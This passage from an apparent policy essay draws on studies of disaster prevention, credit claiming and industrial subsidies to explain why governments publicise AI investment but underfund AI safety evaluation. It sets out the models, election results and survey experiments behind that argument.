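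These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that competent ministers are twice as likely to manage an opening, which is why an opening earns credit. If the chances were 55% and 45%, an opening would raise the belief that a minister is competent only to 55%. Raising the chance of an opening from 45% to 55% would then add one point, about the same as halving the accident risk. A voter who had watched governments cancel and revive the Edinburgh supercomputer for budgetary and party reasons might reasonably think that openings are weak evidence of competence.

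### What the formal models add

In the example, the voter interprets events, but the minister does not anticipate her interpretation. In formal models of this problem, both sides think ahead, and politicians choose their spending knowing how voters will interpret it.

*Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (Rogoff, 1990) models the timing of government spending around elections. Voters and politicians in the model are both rational, but politicians temporarily know more about their own competence. A government turns taxes into current services and public investment, and a more competent government gets more out of the same taxes. Voters see taxes and services immediately but find out about investment only later.

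Suppose that with 100 of taxes a competent government can produce 120 and an incompetent one 100. If voters see services worth 80, they cannot tell whether a competent government is investing 40 or an incompetent one is investing 20. Before an election, the competent government can raise services to 95 and still have 25 left to invest. An incompetent government that did the same would have only 5 left, and it will not do this just to stay in office if it cares enough about the country's future. Voters can therefore treat generous services as a sign of competence. But this makes taxes too low, current spending too high and investment too low just before elections. Because these pre-election budgets give voters accurate information, Rogoff doubted that rules against them would always leave voters better off.

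*Democracy, visibility and public good provision* (Mani and Mukand, 2007) is a closer match for AI. It examines why elected governments in India had prevented famines but not chronic malnutrition. Malnutrition killed far more people, but a famine concentrates its deaths in one place and time. In the paper's model, a government provides two public goods, and the result for each is the sum of the government's ability, the resources it puts in, and luck. Voters see the results but not the resources. They judge the government's ability from both results and give more weight to the one that luck affects less.

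Suppose voters start out unsure of the government's ability, with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Luck has a variance of 1 for the visible good and 4 for the less visible one. Voters weight each piece of evidence in proportion to one divided by its variance, so an extra unit of the visible good raises their estimate of the government's ability by 0.44, and an extra unit of the less visible good raises it by 0.11. The government therefore spends on the visible good until another unit of it costs four times as much as another unit of the less visible good.

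Mani and Mukand showed that a government would favour the visible good even if voters got almost no benefit from it, because voters in their model use results only to judge the government's ability. Voters expect the extra spending and allow for it, so in equilibrium it does not improve the government's reputation. But any government that stopped spending this way would look less able than it is.

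Low visibility has two causes in this account, and both apply to AI oversight. The outcome may be hard to observe, as malnutrition is, or it may be easy to observe but depend on so many other things that voters can learn little about the government from it. Literacy, for example, also depends on parents and teachers. Voters would struggle to observe how safe AI models are, and even if they could, they would have to separate the government's contribution from that of the developers, who do most of the safety work.

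Mani and Mukand found that stronger electoral competition makes the government work harder overall but at first widens the gap between visible and less visible goods. The gap narrows only at high levels of democracy. Provision of less visible goods can settle at either a high or a low level, depending on what voters expect, so campaigns and the press have some power to change how much is provided.

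The model's assumption that voters cannot see how the government divides its resources is weak for rich democracies. It is reasonable where budgets are unreliable and many people cannot read, but Britain, for example, publishes the AI Security Institute's annual budget. The model still works if hardly any voters look it up, but a journalist can report the figure to them.

Voters can see some oversight work but not all of it. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, modelled voters, a government and a terrorist organisation, and divided counterterrorism into tactic-specific measures that voters can observe and general measures that they cannot. Voters can see airport passenger screening, which mainly stops attacks on planes, but not the infiltration of a terrorist network, which may stop any kind of attack.

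In counterterrorism, voters can reward only the measures they see. If the government wants to spend less on security than voters would like, it cuts hidden work first and overspends on visible measures. Terrorists then switch to a tactic that nobody is guarding against. A government that shared voters' priorities would have no reason to skew its spending this way. For AI, the comparison suggests that a bigger oversight budget could go mainly to published tests for well-known dangers, while staff who can investigate unfamiliar failures remain scarce.

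Hidden information causes the problem in all these models, but *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows that publishing the prevention budget may not solve it. Voters in its model see how much a politician spends on preventing disasters, but not how likely a disaster is or whether the politician is honest. As *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) explains, a corrupt politician in this model will spend on prevention whether or not it is needed, because the politician pockets some of the money.

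Suppose voters think that 20% of politicians are corrupt and that extra prevention is needed 30% of the time. Honest politicians spend on it only when it is needed, while corrupt ones always spend. When voters see the spending, their estimate that this politician is corrupt rises from 20% to 45%. An honest politician who sees a real danger may then not act on it for fear of looking corrupt. Once voters expect honest politicians to hold back, spending looks even more suspicious. Gailmard and Patty found that voters in this position know they are getting too little prevention, but re-elect incumbents at very high rates anyway and would punish one who spent more.

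Their model matches Healy and Malhotra's (2009) finding, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, that American voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, however, reports strong public support for prevention. Hartmann questioned using the model to explain such results, because most of the studies measured votes after a disaster, when nobody could doubt that preparation had been needed. Hartmann's own experiment in Malawi suggests that voters doubt whether prevention works, and it found no sign that fear of corruption caused their doubts.

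The model may suit AI better than floods. Malawi floods almost every year, so voters there know the danger, whereas even specialists dispute the chance of a catastrophic AI failure. Voters can also imagine who might profit from oversight spending. A large developer might welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and an official might exaggerate a risk to win a bigger department. An honest minister who asks for more evaluators cannot easily dispel either suspicion.

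### Police patrols and fire alarms

Politicians also choose between kinds of oversight, and some kinds earn more credit than others. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explain the difference in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They argue that Congress did supervise federal agencies, by a method that scholars had missed when they accused it of neglecting this duty.

Under "police-patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of an agency's work for violations. Under "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Congress then responds to the complaints.

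Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. On patrol, they spend most of their time checking work that turns out to be fine, and the sample they check can easily miss the violation that upsets voters. With an alarm, the people who complain do much of the work of finding problems. A legislator who fixes one of these problems also earns a constituent's gratitude for a specific benefit, the kind Mayhew thought was easiest to claim credit for.

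McCubbins and Schwartz's distinction between police patrols and fire alarms described how legislatures oversee agencies, but it also applies to how governments oversee AI developers. Evaluations and audits are patrols, because evaluators and auditors look for faults that may not exist. Incident reporting is closer to an alarm. If politicians prefer alarms here too, they should be more willing to require incident reporting than to fund permanent teams of evaluators.

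Oversight that relies on reports works only if somebody notices a problem and has a reason to report it. Customers will complain if an AI agent deletes their records, but no one will complain about a model that could help build a weapon until someone has used it for that purpose. The developer is often the first to know about a fault, and it has more to lose by reporting it than a citizen has by complaining about a government agency. According to Benifei, the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a blog post, which is roughly what happens when oversight relies on reports that nobody has a duty to make.

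Relying on complaints ("fire alarms") instead of routine inspections ("police patrols") is a sensible way to save resources when each failure is small and early ones warn of later ones, but complaints are a poor substitute for inspections when the first serious failure could also be the worst.

### Where the theory fits AI badly

Taken literally, Rogoff's model predicts the opposite of what governments do with AI. In the model, voters see investment only after the election, so a government trying to impress them should cut investment and expand current services. With AI, governments show off investment and keep evaluators' salaries low.

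Governments can do this because voters hear about the investment when it is announced, before the centre opens. But an announcement is a much weaker signal of competence than the one in Rogoff's model, which works because an incompetent government would have to give up too much to copy it. Any government can announce a supercomputer, and two governments announced the one in Edinburgh. Fully rational voters should therefore discount the promise until the machine is running. If announcements win votes anyway, the better explanation is that voters respond to the act of announcing, as Grimmer and colleagues argued. Voters might also see support for research as a sign of competence in itself, which survey experiments can test.

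The timing doesn't fit Rogoff's theory either. Much of the £39 billion in AI pledges that Britain publicised came in the seven months after the July 2024 election, when, on his theory, a government has the least reason to impress voters. But this is only one government, and it was new and had a growth plan to promote.

Mayhew's argument also depends on American institutions. A British prime minister leads a disciplined party and can plausibly claim credit for national policy, even when it benefits no particular place. Politicians' need for local projects should be strongest in Congress, and the money Congress set aside for members' own projects in 2026 is consistent with that.

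Mani and Mukand's own example suggests that prevention can sometimes earn a government credit. Famine prevention is the visible good in their model because a famine is so conspicuous that a government cannot hide its failure to stop one. By that logic, governments might guard well against spectacular AI failures but neglect slow or scattered ones, such as unfair loan decisions. Britain's October 2026 package fits this pattern, with its emphasis on biological threats, cyber defence and runaway agents.

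The theory may need most revision on blame avoidance, which can favour oversight once people expect failures. Suppose the careful voter ignores testing budgets in quiet years, but after an incident the newspapers report whether the minister had funded testing. Nine in ten competent ministers would have done so, and six in ten incompetent ones. The incident alone cuts her estimate of the chance that the minister is competent to 33%. Learning that the minister had funded testing raises it to 43%, while learning that the minister had refused lowers it to 11%.

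Funding the tests is therefore worth 32 points, but only if something goes wrong. At the original example's average incident rate of 7.5% a year, that makes it worth about 2 points. If the average rate rises to 50%, and incidents remain twice as likely under an incompetent minister, the value rises to 16 points, almost as much as the extra effort on the new centre. The value rises because someone is more likely to ask about the tests, even though the minister's motives and the quality of the tests have not changed.

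This kind of support has limits, because a minister who wants protection from blame needs a testing body to point to but may care much less whether it has enough staff to find anything. Politicians who behave as Weaver describes would also look for someone else to take responsibility. An independent institute can fill that role, as can a voluntary pact under which companies promise to police themselves.

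## Election results: whether voters reward prevention, relief and new projects

If voters give little credit for preventing accidents, election results should reflect it. AI oversight is too new and too small to test this way, so the best evidence comes from floods, storms and earthquakes. The American federal government spends money before these disasters to limit damage and afterwards to help victims, and Healy and Malhotra worked out which kind of spending won votes.

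### Disaster money and the presidential vote

Their study covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and the 3,141 US counties, excluding Alaska, which does not report results by county. For each county, they recorded the vote share of the sitting president's party and the federal disaster money it received in the three years before the election.

Federal accounts record the county and programme of every payment, so Healy and Malhotra could separate relief from preparedness spending. Relief included compensation to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control works, planning for hurricanes and earthquakes, and training for fire crews. Healy and Malhotra left out a large firefighting programme that grew after the attacks of September 2001, because much of it concerned terrorism, but the results were very similar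 with it included.

Healy and Malhotra used county fixed effects, which give each county its own baseline, to compare each county with itself at other elections. Comparing different counties would mislead, because a county on the Florida coast differs from one in Nebraska in many ways that affect both its disasters and its politics. Year fixed effects remove whatever moved the whole country in a given year, such as a recession. Healy and Malhotra could then test whether a county swung further than usual towards the president's party, relative to the national swing, when it got more money than usual.

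Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per resident in a county won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The same increase in preparedness spending was associated with a loss of about 0.23 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a gain of at most 0.12 points, so any reward for preparedness was much smaller than the reward for relief.

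Presidents seem to have spent accordingly. A county received 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of its vote that went to the president's party at the previous election, after allowing for the damage it had suffered. Preparedness money showed no such pattern. Before the 1988 election the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent about one cent, or five cents counting the firefighting grants.

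### What a dollar of preparedness saved

Healy and Malhotra estimated how much damage preparedness spending prevented, since voters would have been right to ignore it if it did little good. They compared each county's disaster damage with the preparedness money it had received over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in that money was associated with about 0.105% less damage. Preparedness money averaged $670 million over two cycles and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million was associated with $49.4 million less damage. That is $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in a single cycle.

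A levee keeps working after the next election, though less well each year. Healy and Malhotra assumed that preparedness loses 6% of its value a year, and they discounted future savings by 4% a year. Together, these rates reduce the saving by about a third over each four-year cycle. The original dollar saves about $5.00 in the first cycle, $3.39 in the second, $2.30 in the third and so on, for a total of about $15.

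The $15 is a rough estimate, because the margin of error on the 0.105% alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, which were probably the most urgent, so the next dollar would save less. But even $3 would be a good return. AI evaluation has no comparable damage records, so nobody can yet calculate a similar figure for it.

### Five possible reasons

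Healy and Malhotra offered five reasons why voters might reward relief and ignore preparedness, and they tested most of them, at least in part.

| Possible reason | What their data showed | Does it apply to AI evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Voters prefer private benefits to public ones | Relief paid to individuals won votes, but relief for whole communities did not | Yes, since safer models help everybody a little |
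| Voters do not observe preparedness | Larger projects earned no more than small ones; the study had no measure of news coverage | Yes, since few people follow test results |
| The benefit arrives after the politician has left | Projects that started and finished within one presidential term earned nothing either | Only partly, since a test before release can help within months |
| Voters cannot see the damage that would otherwise have happened | They did not test this | Yes, and more than for floods, which at least leave records |
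| Voters care mainly about the near future | Spending in the election year had much the same effect as spending over three years | Perhaps, for research on risks from future models |

Only the first reason got much support, which makes the study harder to apply to AI. Voters rewarded the president's party for money paid to them personally, but not for debris removal, which is also a form of relief. Almost all preparedness spending (99.6%) went on collective goods, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters dislike prevention itself or just prefer personal payments. A supercomputer does not pay voters personally either. The results therefore help explain why testing AI models wins no votes, but they give no reason to expect that a computing centre would win any.

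### When voters do reward prevention

Support for prevention tends to appear just after a disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, including levees that experts had already called a "ticking time bomb". In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but that can hardly explain the whole drop. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, public interest might fade before a government finished hiring evaluators, given how slowly the European AI Office has recruited.

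Katrina also shows that relief spending does not always win votes. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspected that voters remembered the news coverage of the botched early response better than the money that came later.

In the late 1990s, federal officials tried to make preparedness visible through Project Impact, which gave grants of $500,000 or $1 million to 57 communities and involved local businesses and community leaders. Compared with their 1996 results, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in 2000 in the participating counties than in others. This only weakly suggests that voters reward visible preparedness, because Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other differences between the two groups of counties. The next administration cancelled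 the programme in February 2001.

Voters cannot see what would have happened without prevention, so Hartmann told people what it had achieved. In an experiment in 36 villages in southern Malawi, 810 people were each shown six pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament after an imaginary flood. The descriptions varied at random and stated separately whether a candidate had worked hard on a preparedness plan and whether the plan had limited the damage. Respondents rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness, but they valued a plan that had worked about as much as a candidate's donation of relief funds to the village. There was also some evidence that people who had read about several successful plans gave more credit for preparedness.

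Real voters rarely get such a clear statement that prevention worked, and an AI evaluator would struggle to provide one. In the same experiment, visiting the flooded area earned a candidate more support than any other act on the list, which helps explain why ministers like to be present when something is being built.

The American result may not hold everywhere. Hartmann cites Cavalcanti's research on droughts in Brazil, which found that voters rewarded the president's party for both preparedness and relief, although the reward for relief was larger and more robust.

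### Roads and other visible spending

Politicians have more reason to expect votes from construction. Drazen and Eslava (2010), in *Electoral manipulation via voter-friendly spending*, studied the budgets of all Colombian municipalities. An earlier version, *Electoral Manipulation via Expenditure Composition* (2005), covers about 1,100 of them from 1987 to 2000. Before elections, most kinds of investment rose, while many kinds of current spending fell. Mayors could not stand for immediate re-election, but their parties won more votes if investment had risen, unless the mayor had run a large deficit in the election year.

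This is roughly the opposite of what Rogoff's model predicts, and it looks more like what governments do with AI. Drazen and Eslava explain it without assuming that voters are irrational. In their model, voters can see the whole budget, but they do not know whether a politician shares their priorities or is only courting them. A voter who suspects a politician of courting them may still sensibly vote for that politician, who might share their priorities after all.

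If voters punish borrowing, a government that wants to build something conspicuous has to take the money from something less conspicuous, and inspectors' salaries seem an obvious candidate. In Britain, though, AISI's budget is so small compared with the compute programme's that ministers would gain little by cutting it.

Roads have won votes in the United States too. Leff, Nakab and Sandholtz (2023) found that building the interstate highways produced large gains for incumbent governors and representatives in the counties the roads passed through. In New Jersey, Huet-Vaughn (2019) found that Barack Obama's party gained about 1.5 points in areas close to road and bridge projects funded by the 2009 economic stimulus. The evidence did not suggest that the projects won votes by improving the local economy. Huet-Vaughn's other explanation was that people noticed the spending and the signs announcing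 who had paid for it.

Such averages can hide opposite reactions. Brookings' *Do politicians get rewarded for spending money?* describes research on the same stimulus that found extra local spending lowered the Democratic vote in strongly Republican counties and raised it in strongly Democratic ones.

### The factories of the Biden years

Two laws President Biden signed in August 2022 are a closer comparison to AI, because private firms built the projects with public help. The CHIPS and Science Act subsidised semiconductor factories. The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) gave tax credits for clean energy and for factories that make products such as batteries and solar panels. The IRA's supporters hoped the new jobs would also win lasting support for climate policy.

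Several studies have used the 2024 election to test whether voters rewarded the president's party for investment in their counties. Most use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the vote in counties that received investment with the change in similar counties that did not. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* estimates that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, gained 0.15 points, or about 150 votes in a county where 100,000 people voted. The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.10 points to a gain of 0.41. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) extends the test to elections for Congress and governor and reports no consistent reward or punishment in any of them.

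The evidence on the CHIPS Act is thinner. In *Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, pools the Act's projects with those of the IRA and the 2021 infrastructure law, so we can't tell whether chip factories alone won any votes. Each announced project was associated with a gain of 0.028 points for Harris over Biden's 2020 result, or about 0.11 points in a county with the median number of projects (four). By the think tank's rough comparison, federal spending in the 1980s won incumbents about 15 times as much support per dollar, after adjusting for inflation.

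Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, also found no general effect, but counties that faced both competition from imports and pressure to cut industrial emissions moved 2 to 3 points towards the Democrats after receiving investment. Within such counties in Michigan, the effect faded with distance from the site. Voters in these counties may have seen a new plant as a rescue. A data centre is less likely to be seen that way, even in the same town, because it usually offers few permanent jobs.

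### What voters knew

Surveys provide some evidence of what voters knew about Biden-era projects and whom they credited, which voting records cannot show. For *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 American adults in 2024. Only 27% said they had seen a new clean energy project in their community in the past year. People who lived closest to a project were about six points more likely to have noticed one than people in the same state who lived farthest away, but they were no more likely to credit the Biden administration. Across the country, 41% held Biden responsible for such projects, and the share for state governors was eight points higher.

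Governors had sought credit for the new factories. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 factory projects and found that governors commented on more of them than the White House did. Even Republican governors, whose party had opposed the IRA, commented on 59% of the projects in their states. Companies tended to thank governors and local officials, perhaps to avoid looking partisan.

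Interviews around two electric-vehicle battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky, suggest the same. According to the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, local leaders valued the jobs but generally credited their state government and expected the plants to go ahead even without federal incentives. The clearest electoral effect was in Marshall, Michigan, where three candidates for the township board campaigned against the incumbents' support for the plant and beat them by wide margins.

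This evidence makes it hard to argue that politicians announce industrial projects because announcements reliably win elections. They may announce them because they believe this, and the IRA's designers clearly hoped for political returns. When a company pays for the building, an announcement costs a minister almost nothing, so even a small chance of voters' gratitude makes it worthwhile. Ministers may also want the approval of investors and business donors, which does not show up in county results. The desire for credit could therefore explain the announcements even if voters rarely give them credit, but it would be a weaker explanation of why governments spend billions of their own money.

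The 2024 results do not settle the question, because Biden was not on the ballot, inflation had angered many voters, and many of the projects were still only plans. Even with more time, these studies would miss any reward that a government earns equally everywhere, because they compare places. If Britain's AI plan made the whole country think better of its government, a comparison between Edinburgh and Leeds would not detect it. The same is true of oversight, since AISI's work protects no county more than another. Healy and Malhotra could study preparedness because levees protect particular places.

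Technology policy also differs from roads and factories in ways that could push the result in either direction. Voters may see AI investment, unlike a flood barrier, as a sign of national ambition. They may also object to what it brings. Americans were evenly split on data centres in September 2025 and had turned against them by the following year, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Where people oppose a data centre, a politician who claims credit for it could lose votes.

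## Survey experiments: what earns a politician credit

In a survey experiment, unlike in an election, researchers can control what people read about a politician, who is usually invented, and vary it at random. If people who read that a governor won a factory support the governor more than people who read that the governor lost it, the news about the factory explains the difference. However, respondents are not casting real votes, and they are all given information that most voters never see.

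### Credit for landing a factory

Countries compete for data centres much as American states compete for factories. In *Pass the Bucks*, Jensen, Malesky and colleagues tested what governors gain from this competition in a national survey of 1,974 Americans in October 2009. Each respondent read that their state had competed for a new plant with 1,000 jobs. The researchers varied at random whether the state had won and whether it had offered, with the governor's support, a larger tax break than its rivals. They asked whether this would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for the governor. The table shows the estimated share who said "more likely".

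| | Tax break no larger than rivals' | Tax break larger than rivals' |
|---|---|---|
| State lost the plant | 14.5% | 19.6% |
| State won the plant | 35.0% | 35.3% |

The article's text gives 42.7% for the last cell, but that figure omits one term of the statistical model. The published coefficients give about 35%, which agrees with the article's estimate that the tax break added almost nothing when the state won.

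Winning the plant raised the governor's support by about 20 points. Offering a larger tax break helped only when the state lost the plant, raising support by about 5 points overall and nearly 11 among the 453 independents. Voters seem to give a governor credit for trying, so a generous offer carries little political risk, even though much of the research that Jensen and colleagues cite finds that tax breaks have little influence on where firms invest.

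The researchers did not tell respondents what the tax break would cost the state, because governors' press releases usually leave that out. This makes the experiment realistic, but it may overstate the credit a governor would get in a campaign where an opponent brings up the cost.

On this evidence, ministers who court a technology company may lose little support if it later pulls out, as Microsoft did in Britain. But the 20-point figure is probably too high for a data centre, which usually offers far fewer than 1,000 permanent jobs.

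### Credit for supporting research

Public money for AI often goes to research, which creates few jobs and may produce nothing before the next election. Lamberova argues in *The Puzzling Politics of R&D* that leaders fund research anyway because it makes them look competent. In her model, only capable leaders can pick promising projects, so voters treat choosing a risky research project as a sign of ability. If holding office is valuable enough, incapable leaders copy the capable ones, and the country spends too much on research.

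Lamberova tested the idea on 2,246 Americans and 1,013 Russians, recruited through websites that pay people for small online tasks. Respondents compared two similar politicians. One favoured long-term research, and the other favoured education, infrastructure or bringing existing technology to market.

In both countries the research politician looked more competent than every rival. Russians also expected his policy to do more for the economy and were more willing to re-elect him, but Americans were not more willing to re-elect him. Across both samples, willingness to re-elect a politician rose more with expected prosperity than with perceived competence, which may explain why looking competent was not enough for the Americans.

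Her comparison of OECD countries, most of them rich democracies, is less informative. A government that spent an extra 1% of GDP on research had an approval rating about 24 points higher, but the margin of error runs from 3 points lower to 51 points higher.

The samples were younger and better educated than the two populations, which might have biased the results in favour of research. Even so, the American result suggests that a minister who announces an AI laboratory may gain a reputation for competence without gaining votes. No politician in the experiment favoured safety testing or inspection, so we cannot tell from it whether voters would also see support for those as a sign of competence.

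### Claims and achievements

Politicians can also claim credit for things they did not do. *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grimmer and colleagues found that how often a representative claims credit affects voters' impressions more than how much money the representative secures. If so, a government could gain more from announcing the Edinburgh supercomputer twice than from announcing a larger one once.

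Simas and colleagues wrote for the Center for Effective Lawmaking, which scores members of Congress on how well they move bills through the legislature. They collected nearly 3.3 million tweets and more than 84,000 newsletters that members sent between 2017 and 2022, and trained software to identify messages that claimed credit. Members who claimed more credit had only slightly higher scores. A member who often claimed credit (about 28% of tweets) was expected to score 0.3 points higher on a 10-point scale than one who rarely did (about 11%). Mike Rogers of Alabama sponsored two bills in two years, neither of which got past its introduction, and tweeted 42 times taking credit for his work on policy.

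The researchers then tested whether voters could tell credit claims from opinions. In August 2022, 1,000 respondents each read mock tweets from three of four invented state legislators and rated them on five-point scales. Some tweets claimed credit, for example for funding a daycare centre. Others only stated an opinion, such as that childcare should be a priority, and others advertised the legislator's newsletter.

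Compared with the newsletter advertisement, a credit claim raised overall satisfaction by 0.15 points and an opinion raised it by 0.19, a difference too small to matter. Respondents also rated legislators who expressed an opinion as highly for their ability to pass laws as those who claimed an achievement. A second experiment, with 1,183 people in July 2023, used claims about specific bills and sums of money and produced similar results.

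If a firm statement about AI safety earns a politician as much credit as a record of paying for evaluators, politicians have little electoral reason to pay for them. This also weakens the credit-claiming explanation for investment announcements, since ministers could get the same credit by praising AI research without funding it.

The benefit may be small anyway. Members of Congress who claimed more credit had approval ratings barely different from their colleagues', perhaps because few people saw the claims. Only about 10% of Americans follow their member on social media, according to a survey that Simas and colleagues cite.

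Independent information earns politicians more credit. Simas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people approved more of a legislator after reading an outside assessment that rated the legislator effective. But in real general elections, effective legislators do no better than ineffective ones. So voters appear to value effectiveness but do not reward it, and researchers have reached a similar conclusion about disaster prevention.

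### Whether voters want prevention

Many scholars concluded from Healy and Malhotra's election results that voters did not want preparedness. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief.

Among respondents who read no extra information, the median share for preparedness was 48%. Bechtel and Mannino stressed that this was significantly below half, and described the public as partly opposed to long-term investment. Their figures also support a more favourable reading, because the median respondent wanted preparedness to get about fifteen times its actual share. Between 1985 and 2010 the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness got roughly 3% of the total.

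A random third of the respondents first read that better preparation could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they allocated $5.25 million more to preparedness than the $44.4 million allocated by respondents who had not read this, which brought the split close to even. Both Republicans and Democrats allocated more after reading it, but a 12% increase is modest given the size of the claimed savings.

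Price mattered even less. Respondents also said how likely they would be to vote for a dam that would reduce flood damage by about $20 million on a river that floods once every ten years. Average support was 63 out of 100 when the dam cost $14 million, and reducing the price to $2 million raised support by less than 5 points.

Living through a disaster made no consistent difference to either answer, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured it by respondents' own reports or by official records of local damage. This makes it less clear that an AI accident would create lasting demand for oversight. California's voters did approve flood spending the year after Katrina, but news coverage, which reached everyone, may have mattered more than personal experience.

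Legislators seem to misjudge how much voters value disaster preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, in which voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators assumed that the public cared more about relief and were more willing to spend on it. When respondents learned what their state spent on each, and what past disasters had cost it, they thought on average that both budgets should be about six times as large.

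### Asking about trade-offs

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, which the *Journal of Politics* accepted in 2024. Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They defined prevention as spending in advance to prevent a disaster and relief as spending afterwards to respond to one. They also reminded respondents that higher spending might mean higher taxes.

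When respondents in 2021 had to choose a priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey had mentioned prevention or relief, Gilens and colleagues asked what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% of respondents mentioned prevention and 33% relief.

The study also tested whether opposing arguments would change these views. Respondents rated nine reasons for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first, in random order. On a 0–100 scale, support for prioritising prevention was 80 among people who had read only the reasons for it and 72 among those who had first read the case for relief. Support for prioritising relief fell by a similar amount, from 61 to 55.

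One argument for relief was that prevention money is easier to waste or steal because its results are harder to see. This is close to the suspicion of corruption in Gailmard and Patty's model. Gilens and colleagues concluded that the argument did not persuade many people. But it ranked fourth of the ten reasons for relief, and respondents rated it between "fair" and "good", so a minority may well share the suspicion.

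The survey then described a governor standing for re-election and asked respondents how likely they were to vote for the governor. Respondents rated four versions of the governor's record. In the versions where spending went up, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it.

| Governor's record | Average support (0 = definitely not, 100 = definitely) |
|---|---|
| Increased prevention spending | 56.9 |
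| Did not increase prevention spending | 43.9 |
| Increased relief spending | 48.3 |
| Did not increase relief spending | 44.6 |

Spending more on prevention gained the governor 13 points, compared with just under 4 for relief. The share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor rose 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. Healy and Malhotra found the opposite in real elections.

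The questionnaire may have exaggerated the effect. Respondents judged the governors after reading the nineteen arguments, including the claim that every dollar of prevention saves $15. They also knew nothing about the governor's party, record on the economy or opponent. Hartmann's respondents in Malawi, who compared candidates on several qualities at once, gave more credit for relief.

The pandemic may also have helped, since Gilens and colleagues ran the governor experiment in 2021. When they repeated some of the other questions in 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen by nearly 7 points, but a clear majority still put prevention ahead of relief.

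### Unwanted or unheard of

Healy and Malhotra's result could mean that voters don't want prevention, or that they want it but seldom hear who has paid for it. Gilens and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that relief makes the news because it follows a disaster, while hardly anyone reports on a warning system or a stronger levee. Politicians who underestimate support for prevention may also not bother to publicise it.

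The strong version of the first account, that most voters oppose prevention, now looks wrong. People support prevention across party lines, even when they know it will cost them something and after they hear opposing arguments. Some respondents may have given the answer that sounded responsible, but that would not easily explain why so many raised prevention unprompted.

There is weaker evidence that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it. Gilens and colleagues cite a study of a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. People's views on whether government policy had prepared their neighbourhood were linked to opposition to the mayor, which suggests that some voters judge preparedness when they can see it.

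Healy and Malhotra found that large preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones, even though large projects should be easier to notice. Information also had only a modest effect in Bechtel and Mannino's experiment. If Simas and colleagues are right, a politician who tells voters about prevention may do no better than one who just says that prevention matters.

A third possibility is that voters want prevention but care more about other things when they vote. The governor experiment cannot rule this out, because respondents had almost nothing else to judge the governor by. The last two explanations are most likely both partly true, since voters rarely hear about prevention and most would probably give it little weight even if they did.

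Reformers can do more if lack of information is a large part of the problem. Changing what millions of people want is slow, and shielding a budget from voters who dislike it is hard to defend in a democracy. It is much easier to report what a government has done or show legislators a poll. Correcting legislators' beliefs could matter as much as informing voters, because the mistake can sustain itself. A legislator who thinks nobody cares about prevention does not mention it, so voters do not hear about it or reward it, which appears to confirm the legislator's belief.

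There is some evidence that politicians respond to attention alone. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told randomly chosen local officials that a local newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase.

### How far stated support predicts votes

Gilens and colleagues checked their survey against ballot measures, on which people vote directly for or against a policy. They found twelve state measures on natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. State legislatures had put eleven of these to voters at general elections, and nine of the eleven (82%) passed. Voters approved 75% of all 1,895 measures that legislatures put to them at general elections from 1990 to 2016.

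Two of the nine are doubtful examples of prevention. A Louisiana measure let the state spend its reserves on costs after federally declared disasters, and a Missouri one created a reserve for both emergencies and revenue shortfalls. Without them the success rate is seven out of nine, or 78%, which is still about average. Legislatures tend to propose what they expect to pass, sometimes just after a disaster, so the figures show that prevention is no less popular than other measures, but not how popular it is.

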